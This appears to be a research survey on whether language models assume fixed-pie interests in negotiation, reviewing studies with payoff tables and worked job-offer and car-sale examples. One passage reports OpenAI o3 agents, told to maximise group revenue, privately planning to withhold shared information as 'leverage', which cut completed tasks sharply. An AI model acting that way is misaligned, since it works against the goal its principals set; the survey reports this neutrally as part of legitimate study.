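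The projection result is more robust. It appeared no matter which model family played which role, with gaps between 13.8 and 17.5 points, so it doesn't depend on one family's style of negotiating. It could still be peculiar to the one reader.

Li and colleagues do not name the two model families they used as negotiators, so their results may not apply to the model that a particular user has chosen. A frontier agent that Zhu and colleagues tested, for example, matched or beat trained business students. Families can also differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a 48-fold difference in cooperation among models playing economic games. Four frontier models from Anthropic scored between 69.0% and 71.5%, while OpenAI's two newest small models scored between 1.5% and 6.3%. The company that made a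 model explained more of the variation than the model's size or generation did.

It is also unclear how well a perfect reader would have done, because six turns of talk may not reveal every priority and the models were free to mislead each other in half of the negotiations. Their mistakes may therefore come from thin evidence rather than from ignoring good evidence. One study suggests that models do leave some evidence unused. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) used a statistical method to estimate what each party wanted from the offers and clues in the conversation, which led to better results than asking a language model directly.

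### Other tests with a compatible issue

If models generally believed that interests are opposed, they should have trouble even when the only issue to negotiate is a compatible one, meaning that both sides want the same outcome. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) ran this test with an earlier generation of models in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself over a single compatible issue.

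When the copies of GPT-4 reached a deal, they got 99% of the available value. Google's chat-bison got 92%, GPT-3.5 got 78% and Claude 2 got 61%. Claude 2 can't have scored low because it had too many issues to keep track of, since there was only one. But GPT-4 failed to reach a deal in 42% of its games, even though the two sides had nothing to disagree about.

Davidson and colleagues also combined a compatible issue with a distributive one. If the two issues count equally, the two sides can average at most 75% of their maximum, because they have to share the distributive issue. GPT-4 got 72% and Claude 2 got 57%, so GPT-4 again came closer to the limit.

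These results are evidence against the idea that models simply inherit the bias from human writing. All of these models learned from such writing, so an inherited bias should have appeared in all of them to some degree, but GPT-4 showed almost none in the deals it completed. Davidson and colleagues also asked the models what they thought the other side would accept. They checked whether each model's offers fitted its own estimates, but not whether the estimates were right, so the low scores might reflect a mistaken belief or merely a habit of compromising.

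The more recent *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) uses a version of the "New Recruit" exercise with a compatible issue: employer and candidate both want the largest budget for professional development. It doesn't report how often the models agreed on that budget, which is worth 4,800 of the 23,800 points the two sides can earn together, according to the payoff tables. GPT-4.1's final offers averaged about 18,700 points, roughly 5,100 short of the maximum. A shortfall of that size could come from giving up the entire budget and doing nearly everything else right, or from agreeing on the full budget and trading badly on other issues.

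The instructions also made the fixed-sum error less likely. Sehgal and colleagues told the model playing the candidate that the employer's priorities were different and that it should look for trades that create value, so the model didn't have to infer that the two sides ranked the issues differently.

### Asking models about conflict directly

Researchers had asked models about the other side's wishes before Li and colleagues did. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024) includes tasks where models predict the other side's priorities and how satisfied it will be with the outcome. *NegotiationToM* (2024) uses conversations about food, water and firewood to test models on what each negotiator wants and believes about the other. This test can show whether a model gets someone's ranking wrong, but not whether it would miss a compatible issue, because everyone in these conversations wants more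 of each item.

Another approach is to ask a model how it sees the world in general. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a psychological questionnaire that 5,171 adults had answered. One of its scales measures whether the respondent sees the world as safe and cooperative or as dangerous and cut-throat. On average, the models scored lower than people on this scale, although Claude Opus 5 came close to the human mean.

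The scale is only loosely related to fixed-pie thinking because it combines competition with danger. A model could score low by rating the world as unsafe, without expressing any view on whether one person's gain is another's loss. In a second survey, the same eight models all gave answers that favoured cooperation.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model scored within the human range on this scale before that training and below that range after it. If this holds for other models, their bleaker outlook comes mostly from the later training and not from human writing, contrary to the simplest form of the view. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and neither was negotiating.

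Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, looked at models' reasoning while they worked together. They gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the other copies, and told them all to maximise the group's total revenue. Sharing information carried no penalty and the sender kept its own copy, so the agents had no reason to withhold it.

OpenAI's o3 withheld information. In 39.3% of its private thoughts, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, in one case calling a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did this. By automating parts of the task, Yadav and colleagues found that o3 could do the work but didn't share information. When a program answered every request for information, the o3 agents completed 94.9% as many tasks as perfect cooperation would allow. When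 the program made the requests and the agents decided whether to answer, they completed only 15.2%.

This resembles the incompatibility error, because o3 treated a shared goal as something to bargain over. But someone who wants to trade information must think both sides can gain from a swap, which is the opposite of fixed-pie thinking. Because o3 also behaved differently from the other two models, it is hard to attribute the behaviour to language models in general.

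There is also evidence that models can be too trusting. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 professional tasks without telling them the underlying problem, which in many tasks depended on another party's hidden motives. The best model recognised the problem in 27.9% of tasks. In a salary negotiation, for instance, models accepted a candidate's claim to have a competing offer without asking whether it was true. A model that always expected a conflict of interests would be less likely to make this mistake.

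Maloo's results suggest that models are not generally suspicious of others, but trusting someone's claims is different from knowing what they want. For example, an employer can believe a candidate's claim about a rival offer and still wrongly assume that the candidate wants to start late.

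## The view that models see the other side's interests but do not trade on them

If models lose value because they guess wrongly at the other side's priorities, telling them those priorities should fix much of the problem. When Cosentino and colleagues tried this, the informed models could describe the other side's priorities well but seldom got anything in return for satisfying them. The researchers therefore attribute the failure to a later step, turning that knowledge into offers.

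This does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, whose reader named the other side's top priority only about half the time. That reader had to infer the priority from the conversation, while the informed models in this experiment had a list of priorities. A model could be poor at both inferring priorities and using them.

### Buying a car on ten terms

A buyer and a seller negotiate the price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories of a car. Each side values a contract by a private weighted sum of these terms. The weights are drawn at random for each negotiation, although the buyer always prefers a lower price and the seller a higher one. A side's score runs from 0 for its worst permitted contract to 1 for its ideal one. Walking away also scores 0, so almost any deal beats no deal.

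Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving a summary of the other side's preferences to neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both. The summary sorted the preferences into critical, important and flexible, and came with advice to treat the other side's critical items as leverage and never to concede them without getting something in return. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both roles, and the researchers then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

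Both models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the researchers could look for the agents' beliefs there without questioning them. A language model read the reasoning and listed what the agent thought its partner wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the partner's five most important preferences and got the direction right. Informed agents passed about 0.7 accuracy by the middle of the talks, and sellers improved more slowly than buyers.

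That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the informed agents had the right answers in their prompt. Uninformed agents also beat chance, but some of their correct beliefs required no inference, since every buyer wants a lower price. Still, the informed agents' accuracy shows that they had the other side's priorities in mind while bargaining, which is enough to support the argument.

### What the informed side got

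| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The same change with DeepSeek-R1 raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016. When only the DeepSeek-R1 buyer was informed, the seller gained 0.037 and the buyer lost 0.013, though differences that small could be noise.

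Judging by the standard errors, the Qwen buyer's gain is unlikely to be chance, but the seller's loss could be. The averages seem to cover only completed deals, because counting failed talks as zeros would have produced much larger standard errors. If failures do count as 0, informing the seller barely changes the Qwen buyer's average (0.566 before, 0.561 after) and lowers the seller's from 0.388 to 0.314. The DeepSeek buyer still gains under this count, because about as many talks failed with the information as without it. The seller did not benefit from the information under either count.

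Buyers scored higher than sellers even when neither side had any information, but part of that gap seems to come from the scoring. The buyer may pay between $20,000 and $45,000, the seller may accept between $25,000 and $55,000, and each side is scored over its own full range. Any deal must fall between $25,000 and $45,000, so the seller can reach at most two-thirds of its maximum score, while the buyer can reach four-fifths.

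What happened to the other terms is better evidence that sellers gave things away. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't make it up on price, which averaged within $1,000 of what buyers paid when they were the ones to give way. (A seller could still have got something back on another term, such as delivery.)

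### How a concession differs from a trade

In the job offer, suppose the two sides are at the middle level on every issue, with 58 points each, and the employer learns how much the candidate values remote days. The employer could grant all of them without asking for anything in return, which would give the candidate 78 points and leave the employer with 50. If it granted them in exchange for the longest notice period, both sides would get 70.

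The one-sided concession still raises the joint value, from 116 to 128, because the candidate gains more from remote days than the employer loses. The car results are much the same when only the seller is informed. Among completed deals, the buyer gains more than the seller loses, and the sum rises slightly. A rise in joint value after a negotiator receives information therefore doesn't prove that it has learned to logroll, since giving the other side what it wants can be enough to produce the rise.

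Cosentino and colleagues built two measures to separate the two cases, both of which compare an agent's new offer with its previous one. The first is *concession toward the partner*. It covers every term that the agent's reasoning mentions as something the partner cares about. For each of these, *d* is +1 if the agent thinks the partner wants more of it and −1 if less, and Δ is the change in the agent's offer, with the term scaled from 0 to 1. The measure adds up the moves in the partner's favour and ignores the rest:

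*c* = sum of max(0, *d* × Δ) over the terms mentioned

The second is *own gain*, which covers the *K* terms with the largest weights in the agent's own table. Here *s* is +1 if the agent itself wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less:

*g* = (1/*K*) × sum of *s* × Δ over the agent's *K* weightiest terms

In the job offer, with *K* set to 2, the employer's two most heavily weighted issues are salary and notice period. Moving remote days from the middle to the top covers half the scale, so *c* is 0.5 in both cases and only *g* differs.

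| Employer's new offer | Candidate | Employer | Joint value | *c* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the remote days, nothing in return | 78 | 50 | 128 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All the remote days for the longest notice | 70 | 70 | 140 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When Qwen's agents conceded something they thought the partner wanted, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. If only one side had information, that side tended to get the least back for its concessions. Sellers generally moved towards what they believed the buyer wanted. Qwen's buyers held back what they believed the seller wanted, but DeepSeek's buyers conceded it, so the buyers' behaviour depends more on the model than the sellers' does.

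However, a negotiator can bargain well and still have an own gain near zero. Suppose an employer opens by asking for the longest notice period, so it can't ask for more later. If it then gives up remote days one step at a time, while the candidate gives up the short notice period in the same way, the two reach the full trade and both have a *g* of 0 on every turn. A negotiator gets a positive value only by raising a demand while making a concession, and one who opened high has little room to do that. Negative values are more worrying, because they mean the agent conceded on its own top priorities while pleasing its partner. But almost anyone who has to come down from a high opening price will have some turns like that.

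### Prices that follow the first number

Cosentino and colleagues also studied 123 negotiations over a sedan. The final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price. If the two sides had been trading, a seller who cared strongly about price should have got a higher one and conceded on other terms. The researchers suspect *anchoring*, in which the first number mentioned pulls later numbers towards it.

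A correlation between opening and final prices can't show that one caused the other, because a negotiator who opens high may also be more stubborn throughout. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, compared ordinary price talks with talks in which the seller set a high anchor. With GPT-4o on both sides, the anchor raised the agreed price, yet in 32 of 50 dialogues the buyer was more satisfied than without it. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller was aiming for $2,550 and opened at $2,850, while the buyer was aiming for $1,530. The GPT-4o buyer settled at $2,400. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, playing the same buyer, got the price down to $1,950. It paid less than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases, so anchoring evidently does not affect all models equally.

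Some models settle at the edge of the bargaining range, regardless of their leverage. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the median was $225,000, which left the seller with no gain, and sellers played by these models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early. The models mostly ignored changes in leverage created by varying each side's time pressure and outside alternatives.

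Anchoring affected only the split in these single-price tasks, but in a negotiation with ten terms it can also reduce the joint value. Two agents who start from the first package proposed and make small changes to it may never consider a very different package that both would prefer, even if each could state the other's priorities.

### Giving way where people hold out

A comparison with people suggests that some models are inclined to give way. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people and two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, trade coloured chips. Each game has three players, who start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Chips of other colours are worth between $0.10 and $1.00, depending on the player, and each player knows only their own values. Players take turns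 proposing to swap one colour for another, with nine proposals per game. People played only with people and each model only with copies of itself.

People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, and other people often refused. The models made more cautious proposals, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and the other copies usually accepted. Qian and colleagues calculated what each proposal was worth to its proposer, and the models' proposals tended to gain them little and lost them money more often than people's did. Chip counts alone don't establish this, because giving five chips for one can be an excellent trade if the five are worth $0.10 each and the one is worth $0.90.

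GPT-4o and people nevertheless made similar total gains in the three-colour game, reaching 62% and 59% of the maximum, although Gemini did worse. An over-generous offer still creates value when the chips go to someone who values them more, as with the employer who gave away remote days. But the models' generosity also hurt them, because they committed chips early and then lacked them when a better trade came along.

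Sellers in the car experiment who learned exactly what the buyer wanted tended to give it to them. Negotiators with a fixed-pie belief usually behave differently, since the belief tends to make people fight for their share, as Pietroni and colleagues note. A seller with that belief would have good reason to hold back what the buyer wanted.

A negotiator who yields may still believe that one side has to lose, and may have chosen to be that side for the sake of an agreement. Amanatullah, Morris and Curhan (2008), in *Negotiators who give too much*, link people's excessive concessions to anxiety about relationships and to economic costs in both distributive and integrative bargaining. A model presumably has no relationship to worry about, but its training could produce a similar tendency. Qian and colleagues suggest that models learn from cooperative dialogues in which avoiding friction helps,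 get no feedback on results during the game, and may have learned to avoid lopsided outcomes, but they did not test these explanations.

The instructions in the car experiment may also have contributed. Cosentino and colleagues told both sides that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider any offer that seemed reasonable. They also asked for replies of two or three sentences, and any term that a reply left out could take its value from the other side's last offer. An agent that argued about price and trade-in value could therefore accept the other side's warranty, colour and delivery date without mentioning them. But both sides had the same instructions, so the instructions don't explain why the sellers yielded more. In the same prompt, the researchers also told agents not to give away things they wanted without getting something back, but the sellers often did.

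### Missing information and unused information

Pinkley and colleagues found that people make two errors, lacking information and mishandling the information they have. Because only some agents in the car experiment had the information, we can roughly estimate how much a model loses through each error.

In a second set of negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues measured how far each completed deal was from the nearest deal on the Pareto frontier, with both sides' scores running from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.084 when neither side was informed and 0.053 when both were. With DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 0.109 to 0.074. Informing both sides thus reduced the distance by about a third in both models, and that reduction can fairly be attributed to the missing knowledge they gained. Poor use of what the agents knew could explain the rest, but missing knowledge may also have contributed, because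 the summaries ranked the other side's preferences without giving exact weights, so even an informed agent couldn't always tell which trade was best. Requiring agents to write out what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't bring the deals closer to the frontier.

Knowledge does help, then, so the claim that models see the other side's interests but don't trade on them is too strong if it means they gain nothing from seeing them. The experiment's clearest result is that the side with the information doesn't get the benefit. This result concerns how the two sides split the value, and a very uneven split can still be efficient, like the 116–20 deal in the job offer. The failure matters a great deal to someone who hires an agent to sell a car, but it is different from the loss of joint value that fixed-pie thinking causes.

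The experiment also provides little evidence about compatible issues. Each side's preferred car model, for example, was drawn separately from three options, so both sides would sometimes have wanted the same one. Cosentino and colleagues report which side got its preference when the two conflicted, but not how often two agents with the same preference settled on something else.

### Whether newer models use what they know

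Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 are open models from 2025, so the models people use now may not have the same difficulties. The evidence on newer models is mixed.

Newer models show the same odd reversal in price-only bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle over groceries and other cheap goods. When only one side knew the other's price limit, the informed side got less than half of the surplus with every model. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, an informed buyer got 33% and the uninformed seller got 67%.

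The offers suggest why. Uninformed agents knew only a range for the other side's limit and opened near the end that favored them, which was beyond the true limit in about two-thirds of negotiations. Their informed opponents opened more softly and conceded more than agents did when both sides were informed. Knowing the limit seems to have made agents more reasonable, while not knowing it worked like committing to a tough position. The reversal may depend on how the researchers set the ranges. It barely reduced joint value, because at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition.

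When there is something to trade, the newest models can make much better use of what they know. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models on an exchange of two goods, where each agent had plenty of one good but preferred the other. The agents learned either how their partner ranked the goods or exactly what each unit was worth to the partner. GPT-6 Sol's agents reached 97.7% of the maximum joint gain with rankings alone but only 90.8% with exact values, because they more often made counteroffers that raised their own gain while reducing the joint gain. In markets where the second agent had more scope to do this, exact values increased such counteroffers from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, while the first agent's fell by 22.5.

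The agents used their knowledge in their own favour and lost some of the joint value in the process, which is nearly the opposite of the car seller's failure. This doesn't always happen. Claude Sonnet 5's agents rose from 72.1% with rankings to 85.6% with exact values, and both sides gained. When Erdogan and colleagues increased the number of goods to ten, exact values raised the joint gain for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged.

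GPT-6 Sol's 97.7% is the hardest of these results to reconcile with the view that models can't trade on what they know. GPT-6 Sol had the same kind of information as the car sellers, a ranking without exact values, although two goods are far easier to trade than the ten terms of a car sale.

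## The view that stronger models no longer have the problem

GPT-6 Sol's success in trading two goods is the newest evidence for the view that the strongest models no longer show fixed-pie thinking, but its agents didn't have to find out what their partner wanted. The view also requires evidence that strong models find joint value when each side's preferences are private. The best evidence for this comes from Zhu and colleagues' business-school exercises, although the models they tested all date from 2025.

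### A consulting job with six terms

In an exercise called SnyderMed, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate a short-term consulting job. They have up to six rounds to agree on a start date, a division, a city, a monthly salary, a signing bonus and a housing reimbursement. Neither side sees the other's payoffs.

Some of the joint value depends on how the firm pays. A dollar of signing bonus costs the recruiter slightly more than a dollar of salary, but the candidate has debts and values the bonus more, up to a limit. Moving pay from salary to bonus should therefore leave the pair better off until they reach that limit. They can also gain from the choice of division and city, where the firm has a favourite and the candidate has a ranking. For example, the recruiter can offer a city the candidate likes in return for a lower salary.

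Zhu and colleagues had each of 13 models negotiate against a copy of itself 20 times. They scored each deal by its share of the maximum surplus and compared the models with 23 pairs of business students near the end of a negotiation course, who averaged 0.874. In the job offer, if each side had a walk-away value of 40, a score of 0.874 would mean about 150 of the 160 points, while settling on the middle level for every issue would score 0.45.

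The table gives the results for nine of the models without added scaffolding. Its last column shows how often each model reported its own payoff exactly right in two other exercises with several issues.

| Negotiators | Share of maximum surplus | Compared with students | Own payoff correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | Higher | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | Higher | 94.6% |
| Grok 4 | 0.943 | Higher | 93.5% |
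| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | No significant difference | 100% |
| Business students | 0.874 | | |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | No significant difference | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | Lower | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | Lower | 83.0% |
| o4-mini (high reasoning effort) | 0.780 | Lower | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | Lower | 12.0% |

GPT-5's lead over the students is large. In a random pairing of one GPT-5 deal with one student deal, the GPT-5 deal would have the higher joint value about 59 percentage points more often than the lower one. GPT-5.2 narrowly missed a significant lead, and its median of 0.965 matched those of Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Its average is lower because some of its runs went much worse than usual.

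Claude Opus 4.5 fits this view less well. It came out about three months after GPT-5, yet its copies did worse than the students. Their deals also varied much less than the students' did. The copies seem more likely to have missed the same trade repeatedly than to have been occasionally careless, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Claude Opus 4.5 also took the largest average share of the surplus, 58.9%, when the 13 models negotiated several issues against one another, although several rivals were statistically close. Zhu and colleagues' leaderboard, built from those games, ranks models by how much they take from an opponent. A high rank is therefore not evidence that a model finds joint gains, and Claude Opus 4.5's results show that a model can be much better at one than the other.

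So "stronger" can't simply mean newer or higher on a leaderboard. The pattern is clearer within model families. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4.1, and Grok 4 did better than Grok 3.

Two features of the design flatter the models a little. To enter the study through the original screening, a model had to complete SnyderMed itself in six out of six trial runs, with matching terms and a gain for both sides. Only 20 of the 149 models that got as far as this test passed it. The averages also leave out runs without a verified deal, of which GPT-5 had one and Grok 4 had two. If those runs count as zero, GPT-5 falls to 0.912, which is still above the students, but Grok 4 falls to 0.849. (Counting them as zero may be too harsh, because a run also failed if the two copies wrote down different terms.)

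### Gains that SnyderMed doesn't test

Zhu and colleagues describe trades in the SnyderMed exercise but no term on which both sides clearly want the same thing. GPT-5's score is therefore good evidence that the fixed-sum error did little harm to its result there, but it can't show whether GPT-5 makes the incompatibility error. Li and colleagues' most striking result, the failure to spot a compatible issue, could still hold for GPT-5.

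The exercise also lacks a baseline for chance, because Zhu and colleagues compare the models with students rather than with a random acceptable deal. A middle split is hard to define too, since there is no option halfway between two start dates or two cities. A pair with no insight will pick the better of two start dates half the time, compared with a fifth of the time in the job offer, so the weakest models' scores may owe a good deal to luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for GPT-5's score, which is very close to the maximum.

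The researchers didn't ask the models to estimate the other side's priorities, either. Two copies of a model might do well because both readily disclose their priorities. A user whose agent faces a more guarded partner may not get the same result.

### GPT-5 against students

A second exercise, Hire Talent, is a better test of that because the opponents are human. A recruiter and a candidate for a senior marketing job negotiate seven terms: start date, location, salary, remote work, signing bonus, vacation and a special assignment that is only possible with one of the start dates. Students did the exercise as a take-home assignment right after being taught to negotiate several issues at once. GPT-5 had a scaffold in this exercise, though the same scaffold had made no detectable difference to its SnyderMed scores.

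Of 55 sessions, 51 ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues analysed 40 of these, balanced by role and by who spoke first. The students averaged 28,388 points above their walk-away value and GPT-5 averaged 22,682, a difference that could well be due to chance. With 40 deals, the study could reliably detect only a medium or larger difference, and Zhu and colleagues claim only that they found no sign of one.

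This result concerns how the two sides divided the surplus. A pair that missed every trade and then split what was left evenly would also look like a draw. The total would be better evidence of fixed-pie thinking, but Zhu and colleagues report it only in points (51,070 on average), not as a share of the maximum, and no pairs of students played Hire Talent for comparison. Unlike SnyderMed, Hire Talent seems to include a compatible issue, because both sides lean towards more work in the office. How often GPT-5 and the students agreed on that issue would directly test for the incompatibility error, but the published results don't include this.

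GPT-5 did beat students in a third exercise, a negotiation over the price of a property, where it took about 60% of a $200,000 surplus. But this shows only that it is good at claiming value.

### How much capability matters when the payoffs are known

Zhu and colleagues' 13 models differ in many ways besides capability. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares models more systematically. It sorts nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba into baseline, mid-tier and flagship groups, and reports 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between a buyer and a seller.

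The two sides negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The payment only moves money from one side to the other, while the quantity determines their joint profit. The buyer has private information about demand, so the two sides can easily settle on an order that is too large or too small. They can therefore increase their joint profit by finding a better quantity, even though they negotiate only two terms.

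Flagship models realised 98.9% of the maximum surplus and baseline models 91.0%, before deducting any cost of delay. Liang and Xu divided the variation in efficiency produced by their design among several factors and attributed about 66% of it to capability. Baseline models also made cruder mistakes, accepting a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagship models.

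The flagship models took longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75. Liang and Xu think that capable agents use the extra rounds to search for a better contract instead of settling on their first rough offer. If delay reduces a deal's value, the extra rounds shrink the flagship models' lead. As a rough estimate, the additional half-round would erase that lead if each round of delay reduced the deal's value by about 15%. But Liang and Xu treat the loss from delay as a stress test, not as an estimate of the real loss.

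The study is more seriously limited as evidence about fixed-pie thinking because its prompts gave both agents the payoff formulas. Neither had to guess what the other side valued, and the seller only had to work out how high demand was. A baseline model could have understood that both sides can gain and still have got the quantity wrong. The results show that capable models are better at finding the best contract once they know how the payoffs work. The study didn't test whether they are also better at discovering what the other side wants.

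### Newer models that leave a third of the value behind

*From Chats to Markets* provides the strongest evidence against the view. It tested newer models than Zhu and colleagues did, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 160 tasks involve buying goods, ordering food, hailing rides and renting apartments. The two sides negotiate the price and other terms, such as delivery time, return policy or lease length. They value these terms differently, and neither side knows how much the other values them.

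These tasks clearly offer joint value. For example, if each day of faster delivery is worth $3 to the buyer and costs the seller $2, delivering four days sooner creates $4 of joint value, and a $10 price increase would split it evenly.

The agents nearly always reached an agreement, but on average their agreements captured only 57% to 67% of the maximum joint surplus, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. Claude came within about 5% of the maximum most often, but did so in only about a fifth of its agreements. In SnyderMed, by contrast, at least half of the deals made by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 would have met this standard. GPT-5's median deal there captured 97.6% of the surplus.

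The models look even worse on the benchmark's headline score, where Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 42.3 out of 100. The score multiplies the two sides' shares together rather than measuring the percentage of joint value they capture, so it also penalises uneven splits, and it falls slightly with every round. A deal that captured the entire joint surplus in the first round but divided it 90 to 10 would score 48.8.

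Three-quarters of the tasks also have several buyers or several sellers. The researchers calculate the maximum over every possible pair, so two agents who find the best terms for their pair still lose points if one of them should have dealt with somebody else. But this accounts for little of the gap. With failed and loss-making deals counted as zero, Gemini 3.1 Pro realised 58% of the maximum with one buyer and one seller, and 52% in the larger markets.

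Even in this study, stronger models did better. When failures are counted the same way across all 160 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro realised 54% of the maximum, Claude Sonnet 4.6 43% and GPT-5.4 41%. The two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B, realised 35% and 29%. These results are therefore consistent with the view of Zhu and colleagues, and of Liang and Xu, that capability helps, but they conflict with the bolder claim that the best models have little left to gain.

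Shah and colleagues' experiment could not test whether stronger models have outgrown fixed-pie thinking, although they concluded in December 2025 that better models do not negotiate better. Only the price was at stake in their house sale, so a model that had outgrown fixed-pie thinking would have had no chance to show it. Their four small models also covered a narrow range of capability.

### Why the scores differ

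GPT-5.4 is a later model than GPT-5, so its much lower scores are unlikely to be due to a lack of capability. The partner doesn't explain them either, because in both studies a model negotiated with a copy of itself. The number of issues also doesn't explain them, because the shopping and rental contracts seem to have fewer terms than SnyderMed, with three or four for each product compared with six.

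The kind of terms may matter more. In *From Chats to Markets*, many terms are continuous quantities, such as the number of days until delivery, and the joint value changes by the same amount with each step. The best contract therefore sets every such term at one end of its range and uses the price to compensate whoever loses by it. Two agents who meet halfway on delivery time get only half of the possible gain from it. Agents have less opportunity to make this mistake in SnyderMed, because they must choose a particular city, division and start date. If models tend to split the difference, they would lose more of the possible gain in a shop than in a job negotiation, even with equally accurate beliefs about the other side.

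The instructions also differed. Before each message, agents in *From Chats to Markets* wrote a private note about the other side's price limit, its tactics and their own best strategy. They weren't explicitly asked which of the other terms the other side cared about, so the note may have steered them towards price, the one term that can't create joint value. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, while Zhu and colleagues kept the default reasoning settings. The limit could have held back models that normally reason at length before answering, though nobody has tested how much of the gap it explains.

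Arithmetic is another possible explanation, but good arithmetic is evidently not enough to find joint gains, and it may not even be necessary. The four models with the highest scores in SnyderMed all computed their payoffs correctly more than 93% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both low scores and poor arithmetic. But o4-mini was right 95.8% of the time and reached only 0.780. Grok 3 was right 15.3% of the time and did about as well as the students, and with a scaffold it reached 0.962 although its arithmetic was no better. This may be partly because the measure counts an answer that is off by one point as wrong, while a rough sense of which terms matter most is often enough to make a trade.

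Familiarity with the material could also have helped GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues adapted their exercises from business-school courses, and language models have probably been trained on a lot of advice about job offers. That training may let a model predict that candidates like money up front and that firms care where people work, before the other side has mentioned either. Far less has been written about how a restaurant and its customer should trade delivery speed against condiments.

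This kind of knowledge helps an ordinary job candidate but would not work for one with unusual preferences. It would also make GPT-5 look better at understanding its partner than it is. A researcher could check for this by reversing some of the payoffs in SnyderMed, for instance by making the candidate prefer a higher salary to a signing bonus. If GPT-5 still reached about 0.96, it would have to be learning from the conversation what its partner wants.

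## Whether a neutral mediator escapes the problem

Most of the models discussed so far bargained for one side, so they had priorities of their own to project onto the other. If models do this when they have little evidence, as Li and colleagues found, a mediator should at least avoid that mistake, because it has no stake in the dispute.

A mediator can also learn what the two sides would hide from each other. In the job offer, a candidate who admits to caring much more about remote days than about the notice period gives the employer a reason to demand a large concession in return for remote days. Telling a mediator who keeps the secret is safer. If the employer also tells the mediator that it cares more about the notice period, the mediator can propose the trade even though neither side has told the other its priorities.

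### Observers without a side

In the first of Thompson's three experiments, partisan and non-partisan observers watched a negotiation. The non-partisan observers detected compatible interests more often than the negotiators did.

The other two experiments suggest this was not just because the observers had less to do. Being highly involved or being held accountable for their judgments made non-partisan observers more accurate and partisan observers less accurate. Trying harder therefore seems to help only people who haven't taken a side. Partisans and non-partisans remembered the videotape equally well, so the partisans probably interpreted the same evidence differently.

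It isn't clear that models benefit in the same way. In Li and colleagues' study, the uninvolved reader was no better at recognising the compatible issue than the reader in the negotiator's place. But the uninvolved reader still had a stake, so it wasn't neutral in Thompson's sense. A reader with no payoff table would be a fairer test.

### A mediator that knows the payoffs

Erdogan and colleagues tested a neutral mediator in 30 of their two-good markets. They told a third copy of the model to propose a trade that would maximise the pair's total gain, which each agent could privately accept or reject. When the mediator knew exactly what each unit was worth to each agent, the total gain was close to the maximum. When it knew only how each agent ranked the goods, or nothing about their preferences, the pair did worse than agents who negotiated directly.

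The poor result with rankings is surprising because rankings were enough to find the best trade. Suppose one agent has four apples and one pear but prefers pears, and the other has four pears and one apple but prefers apples. Swapping four apples for four pears benefits both, whatever the exact values. In these markets, it also produces the largest total gain, twice that of swapping two for two. The mediator knew what each agent had, so it could have found this trade. Erdogan and colleagues don't report whether the mediators proposed smaller swaps or whether the agents rejected good proposals.

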